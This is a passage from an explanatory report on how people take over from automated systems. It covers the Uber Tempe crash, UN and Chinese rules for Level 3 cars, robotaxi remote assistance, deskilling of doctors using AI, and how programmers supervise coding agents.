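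When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and it removed the one-second delay. The software no longer discarded an object's earlier positions when its class changed. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

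The changes show that Uber could solve the technical problems that had led it to switch off the Volvo system. Uber also limited the cars to 40 km/h, which makes every takeover easier. One crash isn't enough to determine which of these measures matters most, but several of them would have worked even if the operator had never looked up.

### What the crash is evidence of

The crash is widely cited partly because it was the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. The NTSB made it a focus of testimony to the US Senate about how companies should test such cars, and officials in Pennsylvania told investigators that it had significantly influenced their guidance on testing. The crash also left an unusually detailed record, which let investigators match what the car had detected to where its supervisor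 was looking, to the tenth of a second.

The record of the crash is good evidence of failed monitoring. The operator had at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limits and included practice with motorised dummy pedestrians. She knew the road, and Uber paid her to watch it. Training and a written rule did not keep her eyes on the road, so it would be unwise to assume that they will work for ordinary owners, who get much less of either. The NTSB has since blamed driver inattention and overreliance for crashes in privately owned cars with partial automation.

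The crash is much weaker evidence about long periods of automated driving. The system had been on for only 19 minutes since the last takeover, though the operator had supervised it for most of her 39 minutes on public roads. That is long enough for the decline seen in vigilance experiments. But she had the phone with her from the start, so the effect of time can't be separated from the effect of the phone.

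The NTSB found no evidence that the driver was fatigued, though the interviews, phone records and witness accounts it relied on can't show how well she slept. She had finished her previous shift early that morning, then had time for seven hours of sleep before travelling to Tucson and back to see her family.

The case also provides almost no information about takeover time or quality after a request, because it includes only one request that came in time. The driver's last-moment swerve doesn't show that automation had damaged her driving skills, because no one could have avoided Herzberg in 0.02 seconds.

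Researchers and reporters know about this trip because someone died. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but nobody has published how often operators on those trips looked at their phones or caught a failure in time. The crash shows that a supervisor can fail in this way, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

### The dispute over blame

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In 2019, prosecutors said they had found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who had told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. The charge carried a prison sentence of at least one year, according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*.

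The backup driver pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). The plea agreement allowed the court to treat the offence as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether an attentive operator could have stopped the car in time.

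The NTSB had named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and safeguards against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. By regulation, the NTSB doesn't assign fault or legal liability. But Green argues that most readers will take "probable cause" to mean blame, and that investigators tend to apply the term to the last person who could have acted.

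He would place more of the responsibility on Uber, which had months to foresee the problem, and on Herzberg, who could have waited for the car to pass. He also says that the NTSB left the software's failure out of the causes it listed for the crash. The NTSB's statement of probable cause doesn't mention the software directly, but it criticises the software's design in several of its formal findings.

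The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had only limited control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it. The outcome in Tempe looks much like this, since the operator was convicted and the company that designed the car, the shifts and the checks was not.

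How much control she had is harder to judge. She could take over at any time by steering, braking or pressing a knob, which is more than many operators can do when automation goes wrong. But Uber's design suppressed braking when a crash was imminent and relied on her to notice the danger without an alert. The designers had left her with the part of the job they could not automate, a problem Bainbridge had warned about.

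The main counterargument is that the operator broke a clear rule. Uber banned phone use while driving and could fire operators for it. Landsberg wrote that the operator knew about the ban. Green says that nobody could watch the same road attentively for 73 laps, and the vigilance research supports him. But to follow the rule, operators only had to leave their phones alone, which is much easier than never letting their minds wander.

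Green also argues that the operator had reason to expect a timely takeover request, as a driver would in a Level 3 car. An article in the Arizona State Law Journal also classifies the car as Level 3. However, her instructions were to find hazards herself, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge about the system as a factor. The alert she had answered earlier may still have encouraged her to rely on the next one.

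The two sides are partly answering different questions. This operator could easily have put her phone away, so it is reasonable to hold her responsible for not doing so. It was also predictable that some of the more than 250 operators in Tempe would use their phones, since they worked alone with little supervision. Punishing one operator does little to change that, while a second person in each car or a camera that somebody checks would protect pedestrians from all of them.

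## Eyes-off cars and the ten-second rule

Uber decided for itself how its test car in Tempe would deal with an operator who wasn't watching, but carmakers that sell Level 3 cars to the public often have to satisfy a regulator. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) has been the international rule for such cars on motorways since January 2021. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it.

The original version capped the speed at 60 km/h, so cars could drive themselves only in slow traffic. An amended version raised the cap to 130 km/h in January 2023, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself while coming to a safe stop. The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. National traffic law, not the regulation, governs what the driver may do while the car drives itself.

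### From the request to a standstill

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The car must issue one as soon as it detects a fault that stops it meeting the regulation's requirements, or an unplanned event that it can't drive through, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. If the event is known in advance, as with a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it if the driver never responds.

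The table shows what happens next if the driver does nothing.

| Time | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Start of the request | Show a visual signal and add a sound or vibration; stop films and other entertainment on its own screens; keep driving |
| After 4 s at the latest | Make the warning stronger and include vibration, unless the car is stationary |
| After 10 s at the earliest | Begin the minimal risk manoeuvre, with hazard lights and a more urgent signal |
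| During the manoeuvre | Slow down, normally at no more than 4 m/s², towards the safest stopping place it can reach |
| At a standstill | Switch the system off, keep the hazard lights on and stay put until the driver moves the car |

After such a stop, the driver can't use the system again until they have restarted the car.

The ten seconds is a minimum wait before the car begins to stop, so the time budget for a planned event has to be longer. The car must be able to wait ten seconds and still brake to a standstill before reaching the event. If it holds its speed v while waiting and then brakes at a rate a, the shortest time budget is:

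time budget = 10 + v/2a

At a deceleration of 4 m/s², this is 12.1 seconds at 60 km/h and 14.5 seconds at 130 km/h. At 130 km/h, a car whose driver never responds travels about 360 metres before it starts to brake and another 160 metres before it stops, taking 19 seconds in all.

The driver can take over at any point, including while the car is slowing to a stop, by pressing the off switch, by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. After a takeover request, they can also just take hold of the wheel, provided the car confirms that they are attentive. Pressing the brake without holding the wheel triggers a takeover request but doesn't end the automation.

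To prevent accidental takeovers, the off switch must require, for example, a long press, a double press or a press of two buttons at once. The test car near Gothenburg had such a switch, and four of the 17 drivers released its buttons too early. Drivers who make that mistake can still take back control by steering.

Once the driver has control, the car must not switch to partial automation. The driver has to steer and control the speed straight away, although the car may fade out some steering support and must keep its emergency braking on.

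### Checking that someone can answer

The car must also monitor whether the driver is available to respond to a warning. It issues a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. The driver must also have met at least two availability criteria in the past 30 seconds. The regulation's examples include blinking, eye closure, deliberate head or body movements, and use of a control that only the driver operates. If the driver has met fewer than two criteria, the car immediately gives a distinctive warning, then issues a takeover request if the warning continues for 15 seconds.

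If a driver at 130 km/h falls asleep just after passing the checks, the car might take 30 seconds to detect it, warn for 15 and then wait ten more after the takeover request. It would travel about 2 kilometres in that time before beginning to stop. This is safe as long as the car can handle the road by itself, which the regulation requires. But a driver who wakes up at the alarm and grabs the wheel may still have sleep inertia, which these checks would not detect.

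The checks are also poor at detecting absorption. Most of the Marseille students who crashed were absorbed in a film rather than extremely drowsy, and people watching a film still blink and move their heads. The rule about stopping entertainment addresses this more directly, but it applies only to the car's own screens, so a film on a phone keeps playing.

The regulation's operating requirements set no limit on how long the car may drive itself, and the simulator experiments don't justify a fixed limit. Without one, the car has to detect how an hour of automation has affected the driver. It can detect sleep far better than it can detect that a driver is only vaguely aware of the traffic.

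### Is ten seconds enough?

The paragraph that sets the ten-second minimum gives no reason for the number. The table compares it with results from earlier sections.

| What the driver has to do | How long it took |
|---|---|
| Switch off the automation in real traffic | Under 10 s for every participant |
| Switch off the automation after playing Tetris in a simulator | 7–8 s for 90 per cent of drivers |
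| Have control before a hidden pedestrian hazard, to detect it as well as manual drivers | At least 8 s |
| Look at a mirror and the speedometer after playing Tetris | 12–15 s for 90 per cent of drivers |
| Place the surrounding cars as accurately as possible | About 12 s |
| Judge the speeds of those cars | Still improving between 12 and 20 s |

Ten seconds is enough for nearly all drivers to touch the controls. In the earlier illustration of how takeover times might vary, about three drivers in a thousand needed longer. It is less clear whether ten seconds is enough for drivers to understand what is happening on a busy motorway.

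If a driver needs 12 seconds, the car starts to slow down at the tenth, and the driver can still take over. With three slow responses per thousand, a fleet that issued 100,000 requests a day would begin about 300 of these manoeuvres a day. Some would end with a car stationary on a motorway, which is also risky, as the two fatal BlueCruise crashes into stationary cars show. The regulation reduces this risk by requiring faster cars to be able to change lanes while stopping, but a hard shoulder isn't always available.

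Drivers who respond quickly may be a bigger problem. The regulation sets a minimum time for the car to wait, but doesn't require drivers to spend any minimum time preparing. A driver can look up, grip the wheel after four seconds and take control with six seconds left. The attentiveness check would not necessarily prevent this, because a driver can pass it by looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning their head towards the driving task. The Tetris players looked at the road several seconds before they looked at a mirror, so drivers like them could pass the check before looking at a mirror.

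The check could also mistake a driver looking at a raised phone for one watching the road, as Ford's camera system could. The UN regulation leaves carmakers to choose their own criteria and provide evidence for them, so how well the check works depends on the tests behind each approval.

Bridging News, an outlet in Chongqing, makes a similar objection, which it calls the "takeover paradox". It claims that relaxed people need five to ten seconds to regain awareness and full control, while current Level 3 cars give them only a few seconds' warning. It cites only "scientific studies" for the first figure, which is roughly in line with the experiments. The claim about warnings doesn't fit the UN rule for an ordinary takeover request, which requires the car to keep driving for at least ten seconds, but it is closer to the truth for a sudden hazard.

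### When there are no ten seconds

A car can't give ten seconds' notice of an obstacle that it detects four seconds away. The regulation sets a minimum distance at which the sensors must detect objects ahead, depending on the car's top speed in automated mode. The next table converts those distances into travel time and compares them with the car's stopping distance at 5 m/s², the deceleration the regulation assumes.

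| Speed | Minimum detection range | Time to cover it | Stopping distance at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 2.8 s | 28 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 2.7 s | 49 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 3.2 s | 77 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 4.2 s | 130 m |

Cars can have better sensors than this, but a car that only met the minimum would need more than twice the sensor range to give ten seconds' notice of a wreck at 130 km/h. The driver would be little help in the time available. After the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, the car would be about 52 metres from the wreck, and stopping from that speed takes 72 metres even with hard braking at 9 m/s². The driver might still steer around the wreck, but would not know what was in the next lane.

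The regulation therefore requires the car to handle emergencies itself. The car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or before a blocked lane at any speed the system operates at. It must also avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes at full force, unless that car has just cut in too closely.

For cars that cut in, the regulation gives a formula. The automated car must avoid the collision if the time to collision, measured as the other car enters the lane, is greater than:

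v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before the brakes take effect. Suppose the automated car is going at 100 km/h and the other at 70, a difference of 8.3 m/s. The automated car must avoid a collision if it has more than 1.04 seconds. Almost nobody could put down a tablet and brake in that time. The requirement applies only if the other car has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds and keeps a steady speed.

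If a collision is imminent, the car must brake as hard as necessary and may swerve if that is at least as safe. It may delay handing over control until the danger has passed. It may also weaken or block a driver's input that would cause a collision, such as a panicked swerve into the next lane. After the emergency, the system keeps operating.

Uber's car in Tempe did nearly the opposite, suppressing its brakes for a second and relying on the operator. The UN regulation recognises that a car may fail to avoid some collisions outside the conditions it specifies, but even then the system may not simply switch itself off. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian walking across its path, but at higher speeds it only has to use strategies that reduce the risk. The Tempe car was travelling at about 70 km/h, on a road where the regulation would not have allowed the system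 to operate.

After a severe fault, such as a loss of power or brake failure, the car may start the minimal risk manoeuvre at once instead of waiting ten seconds. Under the regulation, a car in this state may be unable to meet the usual requirements, but it should still aim for a safe return of control. The driver may therefore still be the last safeguard and have little time to prepare.

The remaining danger is a silent failure, which a Level 3 driver has no duty to look for. Approval tests and constant self-checks can make such failures rarer.

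### China makes monitoring compulsory

China has made driver monitoring a condition for selling Level 3 cars. The standard, GB 44721-2026, is dated 30 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. The industry ministry announced it on 4 August. It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024 (Xiao and Ge, 2026, *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*).

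Level 3 cars will have to monitor whether the driver is ready to resume control, and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when the system has to stop driving and nobody takes over. The automation must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver. Manufacturers must also tell buyers what the system can't do and what their own role is. The government will check all this by reviewing the manufacturer's safety processes and the car's safety documents, and by having an independent body test the car in simulation, on a track and on the road.

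Under the draft, which may differ from the final text, the car would use sensors and biometric data to make sure that the driver was awake and in the vehicle, according to electrive's *China introduces new regulations for autonomous driving* (2026). Manufacturers would also have to show that users had received training or instruction before first switching the system on. Caixin Global's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reported that if the driver ignored a takeover request, the car could move itself to a place where it wouldn't block traffic.

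These checks are similar to the UN ones. They test whether the driver is present and awake, which is easier to measure than whether the driver knows about a lorry in the next lane.

The draft borrowed heavily from the UN regulation, according to Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), a law firm's analysis based on a machine translation. The draft's Level 3 section tied the car's top speed to its sensor range and braking ability. Sidley also found that most of the draft relied on words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient", which leave officials a lot of discretion. A requirement to monitor the driver could therefore mean a strict test or a lenient one, depending on who approves the car.

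### Who is selling these cars?

European and American carmakers have struggled to turn Level 3 into a product. Reuters reported in February 2026, in an article carried by TimesLIVE, that Mercedes-Benz, the only company to have introduced a Level 3 system in the United States, had recently halted its programme and that Stellantis had shelved its own. While the Chinese standard was still a draft, EVMagz reported that Mercedes' Drive Pilot and BMW's Personal Pilot 3 were on hold in China.

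| Company or country | Position reported in 2026 | Reason or plan reported |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Halted its US programme | Low speeds, restricted conditions and limited areas reduced demand; upgraded version planned in a few years |
| Stellantis | Shelved development | High costs, technical difficulties and doubts about demand |
| BMW | System on hold in China | None given in the report's brief mention |
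| Ford | Planning a launch | Affordable electric models from 2028 |
| General Motors and Honda | Planning launches | Both have announced eyes-off systems |
| China | Conditional approval for two models in 2025 | Mandatory standard from July 2027 |

The companies that retreated mostly gave commercial reasons, which are not evidence that drivers failed to take over safely. McKinsey, a consultancy, surveyed the industry and put the cost of developing a Level 3 motorway system at up to $1.5 billion, about double the cost of a Level 2 system that also works in cities. Paul Thomas, who runs the North American business of the supplier Bosch, told Reuters, "We don't know if Level 3 ever makes financial sense".

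Cost and handover are connected, though. A car limited to 60 km/h is easier to make safe, but few people will pay much for a system that works only in traffic jams. The UN rules require a car driving itself at 130 km/h to detect what is at least 150 metres ahead, check the lanes beside and behind it, and change lanes by itself if the driver doesn't respond. Part of the expense therefore comes from ensuring that a driver who responds late or not at all doesn't cause a crash. Stellantis's "technological challenges" might include this, but the Reuters report doesn't specify them.

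In China, by contrast, the government has given two Level 3 models conditional approval, Cheng (2026) reports in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*. 蔺 (2026), in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*, quotes the car industry researcher Ji Xuehong, who expected Level 3 driving to reach large-scale use between the second half of 2026 and 2027. Conditional approval is still far from mass use, and Ji made his forecast before the standard took effect.

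Liability gives carmakers another reason to hesitate. According to a law journal article cited by Reuters, it is unclear whether the driver or the carmaker would be liable for a Level 3 crash in the United States. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide prepared with the help of language models, reports that a draft Chinese traffic law would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations while the automation is active, unless it could prove that the automation was not involved. Such a rule would leave open who is responsible if a driver takes control after three seconds, switches the automation off and hits a car they hadn't yet noticed.

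### Should the driver be the fallback?

Supporters of Level 3 can accept nearly everything in the research on distracted drivers and still think the handover works. A car that meets the UN rules requests a takeover early where it can, checks that the driver is awake, handles emergencies itself and stops if the driver doesn't respond. The driver doesn't have to notice a silent failure or react within two seconds. The road and track studies also support early requests.

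After watching its own employees in tests around 2013, Google decided instead that the driver should not be the fallback. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, still doubts that Level 3 is worthwhile. He told Reuters that carmakers and customers who have tried it find that the benefits don't justify the effort.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, says Level 3 is technically difficult because the car must recognise that it needs a person, warn them and keep driving until they take over. He thinks this takes at least six seconds and probably much longer, during which the car travels several hundred metres. He would prefer rules that allow Level 4 cars in enough conditions to be useful.

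The best reason to keep a driver in a car that can do all this and then stop safely without help is to continue the journey. The driver can take the car through roadworks or off the motorway, where the automation doesn't work, instead of leaving everyone stranded on the hard shoulder. The driver is still partly responsible for safety when there is a severe fault, or when they get control before understanding the traffic. Otherwise, on this view, safety doesn't depend on how fast they respond.

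People readily stop paying attention in a car that drives well, and evidence from Boston, Gothenburg and Tempe supports this observation. This is a strong argument against relying on people to supervise automation, but a weaker one against asking them to respond to a loud alarm. Google's conclusion therefore applies more strongly to Level 2, which includes almost all the assisted-driving systems on sale. According to McKinsey, some carmakers that gave up on Level 3 because of its cost are improving their Level 2 systems instead. Mercedes is now concentrating on supervised driving in cities. These systems avoid the handover problem by requiring drivers to watch the road all the time, which people do badly.

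Regulators are also preparing for cars without a human fallback. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, responded in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that regulators should not transfer responsibility to the user while the system is driving. It also asked them to make the role of any "fallback user" clear and not to underestimate how hard supervising is. Companies that run driverless taxis use remote staff, who face some of the same problems.

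Crash records from Level 3 cars would be better evidence than either side's arguments, but the Reuters account of the debate cites none. A useful comparison would need crashes per kilometre for Level 3 and manually driven cars on the same roads, at the same speeds and in similar weather. It would have to include crashes just after a takeover, since otherwise a bad handover would look like human error. A fleet would also have to cover about 3 million kilometres without a crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that its system crashes less than once per million kilometres.

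The cars could supply much of the data. Under the UN regulation, each car must record every takeover request and the reason for it, how the driver ended the automation, and any emergency manoeuvre, minimal risk manoeuvre or detected collision. After a serious crash, investigators must be able to retrieve at least the previous 30 seconds of these entries, so they could see whether the driver had just taken over. National law determines who can access the data.

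The timestamps are in whole seconds, so they can be used to count how many drivers need more than ten seconds to take over, but not to confirm the half-second delay that Bourrelly and colleagues found after an hour of automation. The required entries don't include where the driver was looking, so they couldn't show whether a driver who took over in four seconds had checked the mirrors.

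## What this implies for rare human intervention in AI-run processes

Drivers of Level 3 cars are among the many people who now have to step into an automated process when it needs help. A remote worker may have to tell a driverless taxi whether it can pass a parked fire engine. A programmer may have to stop an AI agent before it deletes the wrong files.

How far the driving research applies to people who rarely intervene in AI-run processes depends on whether they get a warning, how long they have to act, whether the process can safely wait, how much they must understand before acting, and how recently they did the task themselves.

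| Person | Warning | Time available | Can the process wait? | What they must understand | Recent practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 driver, ordinary takeover request | Yes | At least 10 s before the car starts to stop | Briefly, and the car can stop by itself | The surrounding traffic | Usually drives by hand on other trips |
| Level 2 driver, silent failure | No | A few seconds | No | The hazard, and what the car will do about it | Usually drives by hand on other trips |
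| Remote agent for a driverless taxi | Yes, if the car detects a problem | Seconds to minutes | Usually | One traffic scene, seen through cameras | Answers requests throughout a shift |
| Programmer supervising an AI coding agent | Sometimes | Until the agent does something hard to undo | Usually | The goal, the code and what the agent has already changed | Varies, and may write little code by hand |

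The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is one of the least useful findings outside cars. Drivers spend part of that time putting things down and reaching for the controls, while someone at a desk may already have a hand on the mouse. Drivers also take half a second or a second longer after an hour of automation, but that hardly matters to a person who has minutes to respond.

Drivers often take the wheel before they have checked the traffic, and a reviewer can likewise press "approve" before understanding what they are approving.

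Warnings probably also help people who oversee AI-run processes. The Tempe operator answered a request but later missed a failure that came without a timely request, and people monitor poorly outside cars too.

A danger straight ahead can capture a driver's attention even after a long look away. This reassuring result may not carry over to AI-run processes, because a faulty line of code doesn't become more noticeable as it gets closer to causing damage.

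### How a driverless taxi gets help

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, and six other companies described their remote staff in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator. The largest arrangement they described in detail was Waymo's, which had about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43.

Waymo's agents answer questions from its cars but don't watch the cars. When a car encounters something ambiguous, it sends a question, sometimes even if it could proceed without an answer. Software passes the question to a free agent with the right certification. The agent might confirm what an object is or suggest a path around it, and is then available to help another car.

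Waymo's car makes its own driving decisions throughout, including while it waits for an agent's answer, and it can reject the agent's advice. Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl before sending the agent a proposed plan to approve or replace.

At most of these companies, the person therefore never takes over the way a driver does. Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely as a last resort, but only from a standstill and at no more than 16 km/h. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car on to the hard shoulder at 3 km/h, but says it had never used the tool outside training.

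This division of work avoids some of the problems found in drivers. An agent doesn't have to stay alert through an uneventful hour, and the car doesn't rely on the agent to prevent a collision. The agent also starts with a specific question, while a driver looking up from a film must first work out what needs attention. But if the car misreads a situation without detecting a problem, it sends no request, and Waymo's agents are not monitoring the car for such errors.

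Waymo says the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", including the agent's thinking time. Transmission accounts for little of this, with a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for Waymo's US centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. The longest delay in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, in which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey analyses the letters and some follow-up answers, is May Mobility's worst case of 500 milliseconds.

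The senator's office treats these delays as a serious risk, citing research in which a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving dangerous. But it acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay would make remote advice dangerous. A remote driver has to correct the car continually, so every fraction of a second matters. When a stopped car is waiting for someone to confirm whether a road is closed, an extra tenth of a second makes little difference unless the scene is changing quickly.

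The number of requests would be more informative, but all seven companies refused to disclose it. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on people or how much practice agents get. If each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips produced one request that needed an answer, the 70 agents would together receive about 40 a minute, and each would get one roughly every two minutes. At one request per hundred trips, each agent would get one about every three hours.

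Even a busy agent will have had little practice with the strangest cases. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that Waymo was expanding to at least 15 US cities and that its cars kept encountering situations they had no script to handle. As the software gets better at handling common problems, more of the remaining requests are likely to be unusual. This fits Motional's experience, where unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 per cent of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent by 2026, after the cars had become better at avoiding them.

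### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

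The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reported almost 1,600 stoppages. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. In a filing with the state regulator, San Francisco described three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and suspended service in the area.

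A simple calculation shows how an average response of a few seconds can become a wait of several minutes. Suppose 70 agents can each answer two requests a minute, so the team can handle 140. If the cars send 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will take more than four minutes to reach an agent:

600/140 ≈ 4.3 minutes

The agents in this example work as fast as ever. Takeover experiments can't reveal this problem because each driver looks after only one car. When one person looks after many processes, the time that person needs depends on how many fail together, and processes running identical software are likely to have trouble with the same event at the same time.

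Stopping the cars didn't remove the danger. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first. Advice that treats each car separately may be poorly suited to deciding that order.

Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also removes some human checks. Another option, which Zoox describes, is to monitor how busy its staff are and make fewer taxis available or bring in more people when necessary.

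### A wrong answer in Austin

Agents can also fail when they have only one simple question to answer. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so the law required traffic to stop. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on what happened next.

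The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

This should have been an easy intervention. The car had detected the uncertainty itself and was waiting in a safe place, and the agent needed to understand only one thing. The NTSB hasn't yet determined why the agent's answer was wrong. The senator's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether the pictures were out of date. The first seems a weak explanation because the Waymo staff without US licences work in the Philippines, and the second because the stop arms were still out after the answer arrived.

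Pressure to answer quickly is another possibility, though there is no direct evidence for it here. Waymo assesses its agents on handling time as well as correctness. As with takeover time, speed is easier to measure than quality, and a faster answer isn't necessarily better.

The case also shows a limit to the cars' ability to reject bad advice. They will tend to be least able to do so on the questions where they most need help. Waymo describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because its sensors had detected an approaching cyclist. The car in Austin had requested help because it could not confidently interpret the signals, so it had much less basis for overruling the answer.

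### What happens to doctors' unaided skill

Someone who steps in once a year may get out of practice, unlike a remote agent who answers requests all day. The best-known recent evidence on this comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for growths called polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected polyps on the screen as the doctor works.

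In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four centres in Poland that had introduced such a tool. They looked only at colonoscopies performed without it, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the results for the 19 experienced doctors.

| Period | Colonoscopies without AI | With at least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
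|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After the tool arrived | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the rate had stayed the same, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second period. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

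This doesn't establish that the AI made the doctors worse. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use the tool or go without it, and the study had no comparison group from the same months. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The season or some other change at the centres could also have affected the results, and three months in one country is a limited test. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI.

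A later trial in Norway found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
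|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its rate before they had it, though some doctors' rates rose and others' fell. But the results don't rule out a loss close to the one in Poland. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a final rate from roughly 23 to 31 per cent.

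The results for the less experienced doctors are even harder to interpret. These doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some deskilling, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients while working without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss might therefore be temporary. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when the tool was on. If doctors kept that habit when working without the tool, they could find fewer polyps even though they still knew how to recognise them.

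Neither study tested people who had mostly stopped doing the task. These doctors still steered the instrument, inspected the bowel and removed polyps themselves in every procedure. An AI system that did all of that would leave them much less practice, so even firm evidence that this tool is harmless wouldn't show that full automation is harmless. Airline pilots, who hand over most of the flying to automation, kept their manual skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires.

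### How programmers supervise coding agents

An AI coding agent writes and runs software with some independence. Its user can approve each action or let the agent continue without asking. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved all actions automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among the most experienced users.

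Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions behind them. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it.

The interruptions suggest that experienced users who approve more actions automatically may have changed how they supervise, rather than grown complacent like drivers who watch the road less as they get used to a system. A user who approves actions one by one can refuse a bad one, while a user who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. Supervising by interruption could well be better than clicking "approve" hundreds of times.

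Routine approvals can stop showing that a person is paying attention, as happened with the nudges that Tesla drivers gave the steering wheel. If one action in 1,000 should be refused, a person who approves everything without reading it is right 99.9 per cent of the time, so their record will look excellent until they approve the action they should have refused.

We can't tell from the data which kind of supervision works better, because they don't include the errors that users missed. A user might interrupt because they caught a serious mistake, changed their mind or wanted to add a detail. Longer turns also give users more chances to interrupt. People who dislike the agent may stop using it early, so experienced users may differ from new users in more than experience.

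### Three hundred actions later

Suppose an AI system manages a company's stock, placing and changing orders at a rate of 30 actions a minute. A reviewer notices something odd and needs ten minutes to understand it. If the system keeps running, it takes another 300 actions in that time:

30 × 10 = 300

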